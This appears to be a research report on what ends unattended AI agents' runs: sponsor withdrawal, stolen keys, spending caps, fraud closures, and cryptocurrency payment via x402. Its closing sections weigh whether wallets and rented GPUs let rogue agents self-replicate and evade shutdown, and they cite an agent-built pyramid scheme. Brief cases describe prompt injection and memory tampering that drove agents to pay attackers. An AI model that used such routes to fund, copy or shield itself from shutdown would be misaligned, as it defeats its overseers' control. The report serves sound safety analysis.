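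Sponsor withdrawal is easy to miss because it usually happens through a technical step, such as deleting the server, revoking the key or removing the card. Someone who later examines the agent's records could reasonably classify these as hosting, credential and payment failures, respectively. A survey that relied on error messages would therefore overstate how often payment and credentials failed on their own.

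The competing-risks model can accommodate withdrawal as another hazard, *w*. With the earlier illustrative rates of 33% a year for payment and 11% for credentials, payment fails first in 75% of cases. Now suppose, purely as an assumption, that *w* is 100% a year, which means that half of all sponsors would end the run within about eight months. The chance that the sponsor stops first is

$$\frac{w}{p+c+w} = \frac{1.00}{0.33+0.11+1.00} = 0.69$$

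Payment then fails first in 23% of cases and credentials in 8%. The ratio is unchanged, but most runs end before either fails. The average run shortens from 2.3 years to about eight months.

A rate this high may apply to experiments and product trials, where people check the results and soon form an opinion. It probably doesn't apply to an agent that its owner has forgotten, because someone would have to rediscover the agent before deciding to stop it, perhaps through a card statement or an audit of old accounts. The deployments described here had owners who were paying attention, so they almost certainly overstate how often a deliberate decision would end an unattended run.

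Withdrawal can also be passive. A sponsor may see a low-balance warning and choose not to add money, or let an old card expire because the agent no longer matters. In both cases the provider records a payment lapse, which is what stops the agent, but paying the bill might not have kept it running for long. In the model, if an agent with $600 and a key with an 11% yearly hazard reaches day 40, unlimited money would extend its run by an average of nine years without sponsor intervention, but by about 11 months at the assumed withdrawal rate.

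## Case reports: stolen keys and fraudulent accounts

The sponsors in the field deployments had all agreed to pay. Other people use computing they never intend to pay for, through a stolen key or an account opened under false details. These cases involve human misuse, not rogue AI, but they are useful because a thief doesn't run out of money in the usual way. Something else has to end the use, and some of the reports record what it was.

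### A stolen key that nobody was paying for

In March 2026, attackers stole a model API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR (2026) disclosed the theft on 31 August. The attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, enough to run one agent at $15 a day for almost 110 years.

The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to pay or card that could fail. METR writes that there was "no natural token spend ceiling", and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on such a key. Heavy use didn't look unusual because METR often runs large evaluations, and its staff had grown used to strange rate-limit errors that meant nothing. Its usage dashboard also didn't show every user when the provider was rate-limiting requests.

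Staff eventually realised that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation. They traced it to a server that one researcher was running, stopped the server, revoked the researcher's access and rotated every credential on the machine. The rotation ended the theft, but only after somebody had noticed it. Scheduled rotation would probably not have helped. A key with a 90-day limit, stolen at a random point in its life, has about a 23% chance of expiring within three weeks. A key with no expiry date and an 11% yearly hazard has a 0.6% chance of failing over the same period.

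The researcher had been running agents on that server, so stopping it would have stopped any still working. An unattended agent that shares a machine or a key with a thief is likely to lose access when somebody responds properly to the theft.

METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible, started monitoring for unusual key use, and shortened the life of its credentials. At this pace, keys would have to expire very quickly to limit losses much, since even a seven-day key could have cost $200,000.

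### A bill of $82,314 in two days

Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that somebody used the key of three developers in Mexico to run up $82,314.44 in charges for Google's Gemini models on 11 and 12 February 2026. The developers normally spent about $180 a month on AI services, so the charges equalled about 38 years of their usual spending, and the bill came too late to protect them. The account comes from one developer's Reddit post, and The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) treated it as a claim.

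The developers say they responded by deleting the exposed keys, disabling access to the Gemini API and turning on two-factor authentication. Here too, people revoked the credential, and the reports mention no failed card or spending limit that stopped the thief first. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their credentials. It had not offered to reduce the bill when Maruccia wrote, and the developers feared that paying even a third of it would bankrupt them.

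According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers don't limit how many tokens (the units of text that models process) an account can use. They bill for usage periodically, so a victim may not learn of a theft until the thief has used an enormous number of tokens.

If the account had belonged to an unattended agent, nobody would have deleted the key. The theft cost about $1,715 an hour, so a card with a $10,000 limit could have covered only about six hours of charges. Once a charge failed, Google could have suspended the account, and the agent's log would have recorded a payment failure even though the cause was a stolen key.

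### Spending caps, then and now

In February 2026, a Google Cloud customer could set a budget that sent alerts but didn't stop spending. Google's first spending caps for Gemini projects came a month after the theft. On 16 March, Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced that customers could set a monthly limit for each project. The limit takes effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any usage in the meantime. At the pace of the Mexican theft, spending would have reached a $300 cap in just over ten minutes, and the delay would have added about $286, for a total of less than $600.

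A project cap applies only if the customer sets one. Google also introduced automatic caps for whole billing accounts, but these rise as a customer builds up a payment history. The caps of $250 and $2,000 mentioned earlier apply to newer customers. According to Google, the cap is between $20,000 and $100,000, or higher, once a customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed since the first payment. A firm spending $180 a month would qualify within six months. The thief would have reached a $20,000 cap in less than 12 hours, and a $100,000 cap would not have stopped the theft.

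The automatic cap is therefore loosest for long-standing customers whose cards work, and a forgotten agent with a reliable card runs on that kind of account. Spending $15 a day, it would pass the $1,000 mark in about ten weeks.

Google has since extended customer-set spending caps to more of its cloud services. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that they cover the Gemini API, two services for running code, and Google's platform for building agents. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each cap applies to one service in one project. When estimated costs pass the limit, Google blocks new requests but lets those in progress finish, and it deletes nothing. Rented servers and storage keep running, and the customer keeps paying for them.

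Suppose the forum-reading agent used Gemini and had a $300 cap. Spending $15 a day on model calls, it would reach the cap after 20 days and do nothing for the rest of the month, while its server charges continued. It could start again on the first of the next month, as it could after reaching one of Google's automatic caps. An observer who saw it become inactive on the 21st might reasonably conclude it had stopped for good.

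Google emails billing administrators and project owners when spending passes 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap. Customers can't choose other recipients, so the departed developer may be the only person Google warns.

A cap also leaves a stolen key valid. Until somebody deleted the key, a thief could use up the whole $300 within minutes of each monthly reset, leaving almost nothing for an agent in the same project. The cap would limit the sponsor's loss, but the agent would barely work.

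Once someone lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless somebody raises the limit. A colleague who lifts it to get a service working could leave the account exposed until the next reset.

Prepayment is a stricter limit. A thief spending $1,715 an hour would empty a $600 balance in 21 minutes and Google's maximum Gemini balance of $5,000 in less than three hours. Running out of credit would then stop both the thief and the agent at once, before anyone had time to revoke the key. Auto-reload weakens this protection, although Google lets customers set a monthly maximum for automatic purchases.

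### Thefts elsewhere

In other recent cases, revoking access also seems to have ended the use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers thefts that Google's security business Mandiant investigated this year. LLMjacking means using stolen access to run language models at a victim's expense. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), one thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Charges at some companies reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thief's access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

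That thief was supplying a service that resold model access to subscribers. The service had announced several outages, and Google's researchers think these probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. This evidence from the thieves' side is indirect, but it suggests that customers experienced the revocations as unreliable service.

Rate limits can slow a theft without ending it. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling restricted further use. In a December 2025 forum post, *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a customer reported more than a billion requests over about a month, 99% of which Google refused with a 429 error. The rest still cost $6,909, or about $230 a day.

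A break-in at one company can also expose the keys of many others. On 16 October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, which stores customers' keys for several model providers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that affected users found unauthorized charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. The next day, OpenCode told them to revoke and replace their keys and contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

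An attentive owner would have replaced the key that day and given the agent the new one. If the owner was absent and missed the email, the agent might have kept running until the thief used up its balance or a provider disabled the key. Like GitHub's revocation of old npm tokens, the break-in put many keys at risk on the same day, whatever their age.

### PurpleUrchin: accounts meant to be lost

PurpleUrchin was an older operation whose operators lost almost nothing when they lost an account. The security company Sysdig uncovered the campaign in 2022, in which a South African group mined cryptocurrency on free trials and other limited cloud accounts. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, published in its current form in January 2023, traced the group's activity back to August 2019.

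The group had created more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at the hosting company Heroku. It used each one until its free time or credit ran out, then abandoned it. Some accounts had unpaid bills, so the researchers concluded that the group had registered them with stolen or fake cards. One of the largest unpaid balances they found was $190, although they suspected others were much larger.

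Payment limited how long each account lasted, because the group left when the trial ended or the bill came due. Key expiry hardly mattered, since few of these accounts were meant to last long enough for a key to expire. The operation outlasted individual accounts because the group kept opening new ones. At its peak in November 2022, it was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute, or between 4,300 and 7,200 a day. GitHub would have had to close them just as fast to keep their number from growing. This comparison of opening and closing rates is Qu and colleagues' persistence criterion, applied to people and ordinary scripts instead of self-copying agents.

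The losses fell on the providers. Computer Weekly's *Cyber gang abused free trials to exploit public cloud CPU resources* cites Sysdig's estimate that each free GitHub account costs GitHub $15 a month. No legitimate customer received a surprise bill to complain about, which Sysdig thought might have helped the group go unnoticed.

The services that resell stolen model access in 2026 work similarly, but with keys instead of accounts. They pool access from many victims, so one revoked key may cause an outage without closing the business. The forum-reading agent, by contrast, has only one cloud account and one model key, and nobody will replace either.

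### How a provider comes to close an account for fraud

Providers say little about what makes an account look fraudulent, since a detailed list would help fraudsters avoid detection, but some signals are public. A Google spokesperson told The Hacker News that the company detects and blocks leaked keys used to access the Gemini API. Google Cloud also flags unusual spending in its billing console but leaves the response to the customer.

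Blocking a key affects much less than closing an account. If Google blocks a leaked key, the owner's servers and other keys still work, and the agent's log shows a credential failure. If a provider closes the account, everything stops, and the log may show any of the confusing errors described earlier. Either can follow from the same suspicion of fraud, so sorting failures by error message would put some fraud cases under credentials and others under payment.

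A complaint from the cardholder takes longer to reach the provider. The cardholder tells their bank that they didn't authorise a charge, and the bank opens a dispute through the card network. The network passes the dispute to the bank that handles the provider's card payments, which normally takes the money back from the provider and forwards the reason for the dispute. The provider can accept the loss or send evidence that the charge was genuine. Card networks penalise sellers with too many disputes, so a provider has a reason to close an account even when the sum is small.

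The delay depends mostly on when the cardholder sees the charge. A cardholder who gets instant alerts from the bank can dispute a charge within minutes, but one who relies on a monthly statement can take weeks. If AWS charges a card in early May for April's usage and the cardholder reads the statement at the end of the month, AWS may not learn of the problem until June, two months after the usage began.

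There are few published figures on how quickly providers close suspicious accounts. The case reports record how long thefts lasted, which mainly reflects how quickly victims noticed. The model's closure hazard *f* is therefore still an assumption. These cases can't establish whether any provider closes fraudulent accounts at 1.7% a day, the rate at which closure would be about as likely as an empty balance to stop the $600 agent first.

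### When the closure is a mistake

A forgotten agent can look like fraud to the company paying for it. A developer might pay for the server with a company card and then leave, when nobody else knows what the charge is for. An accountant who finds the monthly charge might dispute it in good faith as unauthorised. The provider would receive the same kind of notice as it would for a stolen card, and might close an account that was legitimate from the start.

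Blocks on leaked keys can also cut off legitimate users. Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on public websites, according to The Hacker News. Developers had published many of them for harmless purposes such as displaying maps, and the keys gained access to Gemini only when somebody enabled it in the same project. Google has good reason to block these exposed keys, but if an unattended agent also uses one, the block stops the agent, and its owner will not see the notice or install a replacement.

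In the thread *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the developers of a student examination service wrote that their product was frozen and their apps had stopped working after somebody misused a key, even though none of their live products used that key. It's unclear from their post whether Google had suspended them or they had shut things down themselves. Like the AWS customer described earlier, whose account was blocked despite a valid card, they could at least ask for help on a forum.

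Resolving a case like this can take persistence. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer disputed charges on a key dating from 2018. After more than two months, support staff were still asking for another five to seven business days. Support told the customer with the $6,909 bill that Google generally counts usage as valid unless Google's own error caused it. Both customers could keep arguing, but an unattended agent may have no one to do so, and an account closure that would disrupt an attentive customer for a week could be permanent.

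Suppose a provider wrongly closes 1% of legitimate accounts a year and reinstates nine out of ten after an appeal. Customers who appeal then have a 0.1% yearly risk of losing their account permanently, but an unattended agent faces the full 1%. If the agent's card always renews and its key fails at a rate of 11% a year, wrongful closure would come before key failure in about 8% of cases. Wrongful closures would have to be much more common than this to stop agents as often as key failure does, and there is no public data on whether they are.

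### How long misuse lasts before somebody notices

Three of the thefts have a known length and a victim who discovered them.

| Victim | Length of misuse | Average cost per day | Who paid for normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in Mexico, February 2026 | 2 days | $41,200 | The developers, after use |
| METR, March 2026 | 3 weeks | $28,600 | Nobody; the credits were free |
| Gemini customer, December 2025 | About a month | $230 | The customer, after use |

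Together, these cases include three discoveries in about 53 days of misuse, a hazard of roughly 5.7% a day. That is nearly 200 times the hazard for a leaked key, which is 11% a year. At the higher rate, half of all thefts would end within about 12 days, and only one in ten would last the 40 days that an agent can run on a $600 balance.

Three cases are too few to support a precise figure, and they are biased towards fast discovery because thefts that nobody notices go unreported. These thieves also spent far more than an agent trying to make its money last would. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Sysdig strategist Crystal Morin says that an attacker who uses few tokens might go unnoticed, while one who uses 2 billion a day may produce a visible spike.

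How visible the spending is also depends on the account. An extra $15 a day would have raised the Mexican firm's monthly bill from $180 to about $630, and three people on a tight budget would probably have questioned the first bill. At METR, the same $15 would have been about 0.05% of the daily usage that its staff took three weeks to recognise as theft, and no bill would ever have arrived.

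## Cryptocurrency-paid compute: how it works and what payment records show

Victims discovered most of the thefts above by noticing strange usage or an unexpected bill. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency may have no monthly bill and no cardholder to complain. Its money sits at an address on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized. Software called a wallet controls the address by signing payments with a secret number, the private key. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, so 600 dollar stablecoins should buy about $600 of computing.

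### Paying for one request at a time

x402 is an open protocol that lets a web service charge a program for a single request. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, introduced it in May 2025. Since July 2026 it has had its own foundation, whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*.

Suppose the forum-reading agent needs a language model to summarise one discussion, and a seller charges five cents for this. The agent sends its request. The seller's server replies with the status code 402, which means "Payment Required", and gives the price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer five cents to that address, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.

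*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) explains that a company called a facilitator then checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's transaction fee. Once the payment goes through, the server returns the summary. The agent never opened an account with the seller, and no person approved the purchase.

The code 402 can mislead readers of the agent's log. Anthropic uses it for billing problems, but it is the normal first reply in an x402 purchase. An agent that spends $15 a day in five-cent payments would log 300 of them a day while working normally.

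A payment can also succeed when the service fails. If the seller's server crashes after the transfer, the agent has paid for nothing. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists this among the main unsolved problems. Losing five cents once hardly matters, but an agent that paid again every minute would spend $72 a day and empty a $600 wallet in just over eight days.

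The facilitator pays the transaction fees, which helps keep small purchases affordable. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the fees for 136.7 million x402 payments came to about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. If it had to cover these fees itself, an agent making 300 payments a day would owe about 78 cents, or 5% of its spending. Zhang and colleagues also describe systems in which the agent submits its own transactions and pays the fees. Networks usually charge these fees in their own token, so an agent without enough of that token could be unable to spend its stablecoins.

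An owner can also limit an agent's spending. Zhang and colleagues describe allowances, which cap how much a program can take from an address, and programmable wallets, which can also restrict the rate of spending. An agent spending $15 a day from a $600 wallet with a $300 allowance would stop on day 20 with $300 left. This is not clearly a payment failure or a credential failure, because the wallet still holds money but the permission to spend it has run out.

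### Leasing a machine from escrow

Paying per request suits a server badly because the server has to stay on between requests. Some computing networks instead use a lease funded from escrow, money that a blockchain program holds for both parties.

In a typical arrangement, the renter describes the machine it needs and deposits money. Hosts (the machines' owners) offer prices, the renter accepts one, and the program records a lease. The program then pays the host out of the deposit as time passes. The renter can extend the lease by adding money. When the deposit reaches zero, the lease closes and the host can rent the machine to somebody else.

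The agent can't spend money in escrow on anything else, so it has two balances that can run out. Suppose the forum-reading agent spends $5 of its $15 a day on the server and $10 on model calls. A $600 budget lasts 40 days if $200 goes into escrow and $400 stays in the wallet. If the owner splits the money equally, the wallet is empty after 30 days. The server then sits idle for another 30 days, unless the agent can close the lease and recover the rest of the deposit.

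The deposit may also lose value if it is in the network's own token. If the host charges a fixed dollar price and the token immediately falls by a third, a deposit that should have lasted 60 days lasts only 40.

An agent whose compute is paid from escrow has no overdue period. AWS may let a debt build up for weeks, but a host paid from escrow never extends credit, so a finance department can't restart the agent by settling an old invoice. Someone who wants to save the agent has to add money before the lease closes. After that, they would need a new lease and a copy of the agent's files from somewhere else.

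### Which parts of the payment check remain

Cryptocurrency removes some of the ways a payment can fail and adds others.

| Part of the payment check | Card payment | Stablecoin payment |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The card expires after several years | Disappears |
| Dispute by the payer | The bank can take the money back | Disappears |
| Named payer | The bank knows who holds the card | Disappears on the blockchain, but an exchange may know |
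| Enough money | The bank can refuse a charge | Remains; an empty wallet can't pay |
| Outside party that can block payment | The bank | The stablecoin's issuer |
| Seller's right to end the service | The provider can suspend the account | The host can end the lease or refuse requests |
| Secret that somebody can lose or steal | Card details, which the bank can replace | Private key, often with no way to replace it |

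A wallet has no expiry date, but it contains only what somebody has already put in. In the model, an unrenewed card usually failed before the key, but until then it gave the agent access to money that its owner went on earning. An agent that pays from a wallet is therefore closer to the $600 agent than to the agent on a forgotten card. The average run on a forgotten card was about 1.7 years, which costs about $9,300 at $15 a day, and a wallet would need to start with that much to last as long.

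Cryptocurrency payments have no chargebacks, so an accountant who doesn't recognise a payment can't have the bank reverse it and trigger a fraud closure that way. The agent can't reverse its own mistaken payments either. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, enough to pay for 82 years of computing at $15 a day. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 worth of ether to an attacker who had injected a command.

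The attacker in the AIxbt case could persuade the agent to pay, and so didn't need the private key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a related attack on agents built with the ElizaOS software, in which researchers induced unauthorised transactions by tampering with the agents' memory. If someone altered an unattended agent's memory in this way, the agent could go on making bad payments until its wallet was empty, and its log would then show a payment lapse.

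A blockchain shows addresses and amounts, but usually no names. Marino and Juels note that investigators may still learn who someone is when that person buys or sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because exchanges often have to identify their customers. A developer who bought stablecoins through an exchange and forgot about the agent might therefore be fairly easy to trace, even though the agent's individual purchases carry no name. A company that holds its customers' private keys can stop their payments.

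*Freezes by the issuer.* Marino and Juels write that the programs behind stablecoins let the issuer block an address and freeze or confiscate its funds. If the issuer froze the funds, the agent could still sign payments with its key and the ledger would still show a balance, but the transfers would fail, even if someone added more of the same stablecoin.

Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, has most of this power over x402. Hodge, of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the value settled in USDC. The trading firm Keyrock warns that agent payments as a whole depend on Circle's reserves, technology and standing with regulators. Even without a freeze, the $600 agent would last 36 days instead of 40 if a USDC token fell to 90 cents and stayed there.

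A freeze works like the model's closure hazard *f*, but no issuer has an obvious reason to pursue an agent that buys forum summaries. The risk is higher for an agent that received stolen money, perhaps without its owner's knowledge. But Marino and Juels point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, which suggests that issuers miss much of the laundering.

The agent's payments also depend on other companies. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) describes Base, the main network for x402, as controlled by Coinbase. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handled 63.5% of the payments on Base. If that facilitator refused an agent's payments or had an outage, the agent would stop buying unless its software and the seller's could use another one. The blockchain can fail too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that Bitcoin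 has gone more than a decade without a major outage, while some other networks have had repeated ones.

An agent that has stored only one seller's address might have money and a valid key but nothing to buy if that seller disappears. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues sent one test request to each of the 910 web hosts that Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services listed for Base. Of these, 474 (52%) replied with a request for payment, and 105 didn't reply at all. The test was deliberately minimal and may have missed some working services. The worked examples don't include this risk because AWS and the large model providers are unlikely to disappear while a $600 balance lasts.

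### A wallet key in place of an API key

x402 can remove the API key as well as the card. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* relays the view of Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, that the protocol avoids account setup, API keys and human approval. A seller that has received its five cents doesn't need to know whether the customer also holds a valid key.

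Paying per request without an API key matters most for agents whose keys would expire before their money runs out. An agent with $6,000 that spends $15 a day can run for 400 days. If its API key expires after 90 days and nobody replaces it, the agent stops with $4,650 unspent. If it pays per request and has no API key, it can spend the whole balance. The crossover balance of $1,350, at which the money and a 90-day key run out together, applies only to an agent that depends on such a key.

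Paying through x402 also helps agents that need several services. In the earlier example, an agent with four API keys and an unrenewed card had about a 53% chance of losing a key before the card stopped working. An agent that bought all four services through x402 would need only its wallet's private key, which doesn't expire and which no seller can revoke.

Removing the API key adds almost nothing to the $600 agent's expected life, because the key had only a 1.2% chance of failing before the money ran out. A seller may also still require accounts and API keys and accept cryptocurrency only for buying credits. The agent then has a wallet key to protect as well as its existing keys.

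An ordinary wallet key is also harder to replace than an API key. The key determines the address, so rotating it usually means creating a new wallet and moving the money there. Anyone who still knows the old key can empty the old address before the transfer. If the only copy of the key was on a server that has since been deleted, the money stays on the ledger but nobody can spend it. Programmable wallets can offer ways to recover access, but somebody has to set them up in advance.

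A thief who steals a wallet key can take the whole balance in a single transfer, whereas the victim of a stolen API key can revoke it and keep any money the thief hasn't spent. When a wallet is emptied this way, payment and credentials fail together, and the public ledger shows only a payment that emptied the wallet.

### Agents that have bought their own computing

*Conway's automaton*, an agent from February 2026, pays for its own server and model calls and cuts back as its funds fall. But its developers wrote the software and the rules for cutting back, and somebody has to put money in a new wallet.

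An agent can run much longer by cutting its spending. Suppose it starts with $600 and spends $15 a day until $200 is left, then $5 a day. These thresholds are illustrative, not Conway's own. The first $400 lasts about 27 days and the remaining $200 lasts 40, for a total of about 67 days, compared with 40 days if it spent $15 a day throughout. But an agent that funds itself by working may also earn less when it does less, and few agents in the field deployments earned much.

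In another case reported that month, an agent used Bitcoin to buy a server and model credits for a second agent. Somebody presumably ran the first agent and gave it access to the Bitcoin, so the purchase doesn't show an agent starting without human support. Paying in Bitcoin made the purchase possible without a card, but the second agent could still lose its server when the rental ended, its model when the credits ran out, or its access if its API key stopped working.

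If the first agent kept paying for both, it would be the second agent's sponsor, and both could stop if the first agent's wallet ran out.

### What the payment counts include

Blockchain records are public, so researchers can count x402 payments far more easily than failed card payments at a cloud provider. Grigera Naón reports that Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* identifies the source as Chainalysis's *Geography of Crypto Report 2026*. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

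Other counts differ because they cover different networks and periods.

| Source | Networks | Period | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Base | May 2025 to September 2026 | More than 138 million | Not part of the count | n/a |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | September 2025 to June 2026 | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | 18 cents |
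| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon | From May 2025; published September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

The two figures from Ling and colleagues add up to 186.2 million payments, not far below Hodge's total for three networks over a longer period. But those payments were worth $53.2 million, slightly more than Hodge's, so the two studies can't have counted exactly the same transfers.

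Chainalysis's count is harder to reconcile with that of Ling and colleagues, who had already found 136.7 million payments on Base by 23 June. If both had used the same rules, Base would have added only a million or two payments over the summer, after averaging nearly 490,000 a day. Some of this apparent slowdown may be real, since Hodge found that the number of agents using x402 fell after a mid-year peak, but some of it probably comes from different rules for recognising a payment.

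Those rules matter because the blockchain doesn't record whether a transfer used x402. The web request and the 402 reply happen off the blockchain, and the ledger contains only a signed stablecoin transfer. Ling and colleagues therefore counted signed transfers that came through one of 30 known facilitators. Counting every transfer of this type on Base would have raised the number of payments by less than 3%, but their value from $44 million to $772 million. A few large transfers can greatly change the dollar total while barely changing the count.

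Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* shows a similar gap, with 109.6 million x402 transactions but only $15.0 million in "adjusted volume", which presumably leaves out some artificial activity. For one 30-day period, a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares $24 million in reported payments with $3 million on the blockchain, which fell to $1.6 million after an analyst removed trades that wallets appeared to be making with themselves. As a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency, a16z crypto had little reason to understate the total.

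Although the typical payment is small, most of the money moved in larger ones. According to TFTC, payments above $1 made up 95% of the value that moved through x402 on Base, so the 87% of payments below 10 cents account for very little of it.

### How many of the payments came from agents

A simple script can make x402 payments and leave the same record as an agent. Hodge started with $52.7 million in payments and removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half, $25.62 million, remained.

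Hodge then applied two tests. A payer passed the loose test if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required the pattern to last for months and the payer either to appear in a public register of agents or to have paid more than one seller. Of the remaining value, 7.5% (roughly $1.9 million) passed the loose test and 0.6% (roughly $150,000) passed the strict one.

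Both tests could miss the forum-reading agent, because it might buy the same five-cent summary from the same seller every time. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would classify such an agent as a script. A forgotten agent is rather likely to buy this repetitively. The low percentages are good evidence that most x402 volume doesn't come from versatile agents, but weaker evidence that it doesn't come from single-purpose ones.

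Ling and colleagues examined whether the money reached an outsider, without trying to identify agents. They traced who had funded each wallet and where sellers sent the money they received, then grouped linked addresses into clusters. On Base, 21.2% of payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed cluster. Another 63.8% stayed inside a cluster that wasn't fully closed. The remaining 15% reached somebody outside any cluster the researchers could identify.

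In one cluster, 337 wallets made more than 31 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' original funder. Such payments cost the operator almost nothing because the facilitator covers the fees. Ling and colleagues avoid calling all internal payments fake. A company that manages wallets for many genuine customers could produce a similar pattern of one funder and many payers.

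The outside payments were worth $12.8 million and came from about 457,400 wallets, an average of $28 each over 280 days. That would run an OpenLife agent for less than two days, so few of these wallets can have been paying an agent's full running costs through x402. Many may belong to agents that pay for their servers and main model in some other way and use x402 only for occasional data.

Hodge estimates that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. At OpenLife's allowance of $15 a day, that would support 11 to 24 agents at a time.

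### What wallet records reveal about stopping

The records also provide limited evidence of how long sponsors keep paying. The Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* gives Chainalysis's figures for wallets that had made payments on at least two separate days. Of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026.

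That still leaves 10.7% with no new deposit in the first month. If the same share missed a deposit every month, and one missed month ended a wallet's funding, the yearly hazard would be about 138%, more than 12 times the 11% hazard for a leaked API key. Half the wallets would lose their funding within six months. This probably overestimates payment failure, because a wallet with a large balance doesn't need monthly deposits, and sponsors who have paid for several months may be less likely to stop. Even at a quarter of that rate, a lapse in funding would be about three times as likely as a key failure.

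A repeat deposit doesn't prove that a person was paying attention, either. Ling and colleagues found operators that funded large groups of wallets from one source, and a script may well have handled the transfers. Refilling a wallet by script works much like auto-reload, and lasts until the script's source of money runs out.

New wallets also start paying much sooner after their first deposit. Grigera Naón reports a median wait of only 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026, compared with 73 days in late 2025. People now seem to fund a wallet when they have a task ready for it. A wallet funded for one task may stop making payments because the task is finished.

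The clearest example of wallets stopping probably had nothing to do with money. Three wallets made more than 27 million payments in November 2025, almost all of them to themselves, and Ling and colleagues found that all three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November. A wallet that pays itself doesn't use up its balance, and three keys are unlikely to fail at once by chance, so one operator almost certainly switched off a script. In the model's terms this was sponsor withdrawal, though it would be hard to recognise from any one wallet's record.

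Agents that pay by card do not appear in these records. According to Dune's *Agentic Payments*, the guide to another public dataset, that dataset covers x402 and the blockchain part of a rival protocol, MPP, but not MPP's other payment methods. An agent that switched from stablecoins to a card would look as if it had stopped.

### Whether wallets make an agent harder to stop

Haseeb Qureshi, a cryptocurrency investor, argues that wallets and permissionless GPU networks, which rent out processors without approving each customer, are already enough for self-replicating AI. The mechanisms above support much of this. A program can hold money and sign a payment without a bank account. A host that accepts any funded address doesn't need to know whether its customer is a person. If the agent runs its own model on the rented machine, no model provider can cancel its key. With enough money, it could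 pay for a second machine and copy itself there.

But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that an operator can still switch off the agent's model or server, so a wallet doesn't protect an agent that runs in one place. Even a trusted execution environment, the sealed hardware that the Spore.fun agents used, leaves the host some control. The survey notes that the machine's operator can't read a program's secrets but can interrupt the program and return it to an earlier state.

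The survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers of combining cryptocurrency with decentralised computing, and calls for research into which threats are realistic. Its disagreement with Qureshi is partly about how many copies of an agent are running. A host can stop the copy it runs, but stopping an agent with funded copies on many hosts would require all of them to cooperate, or some way to block its money.

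Marino and Juels are more worried about what an agent might do before anyone stops it. In their main scenario, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency by any means, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Normally nobody, including its creator, can alter or delete such a program. If the agent's server lease then ran out, the agent would stop, but the scheme could keep taking people's money. Payment failure therefore limits how long an agent runs better than it limits the harm. Marino and Juels propose building kill switches into contracts that agents deploy, testing agents' blockchain abilities before release, and adapting fraud detection to recognise their activity. Juels also co-edited the survey, so the two warnings are not entirely independent.

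AI safety researchers have argued online over whether blocking payments for computing is a good way to stop rogue agents, meaning agents that have escaped human control. One side thought it would be hard to keep such agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to keep them from paying for computing. They also thought a large operation would be easier to detect. The other side replied that GPUs are scattered around the world, that some sellers check very little about their customers, and that countries are unlikely to adopt equally strict rules.

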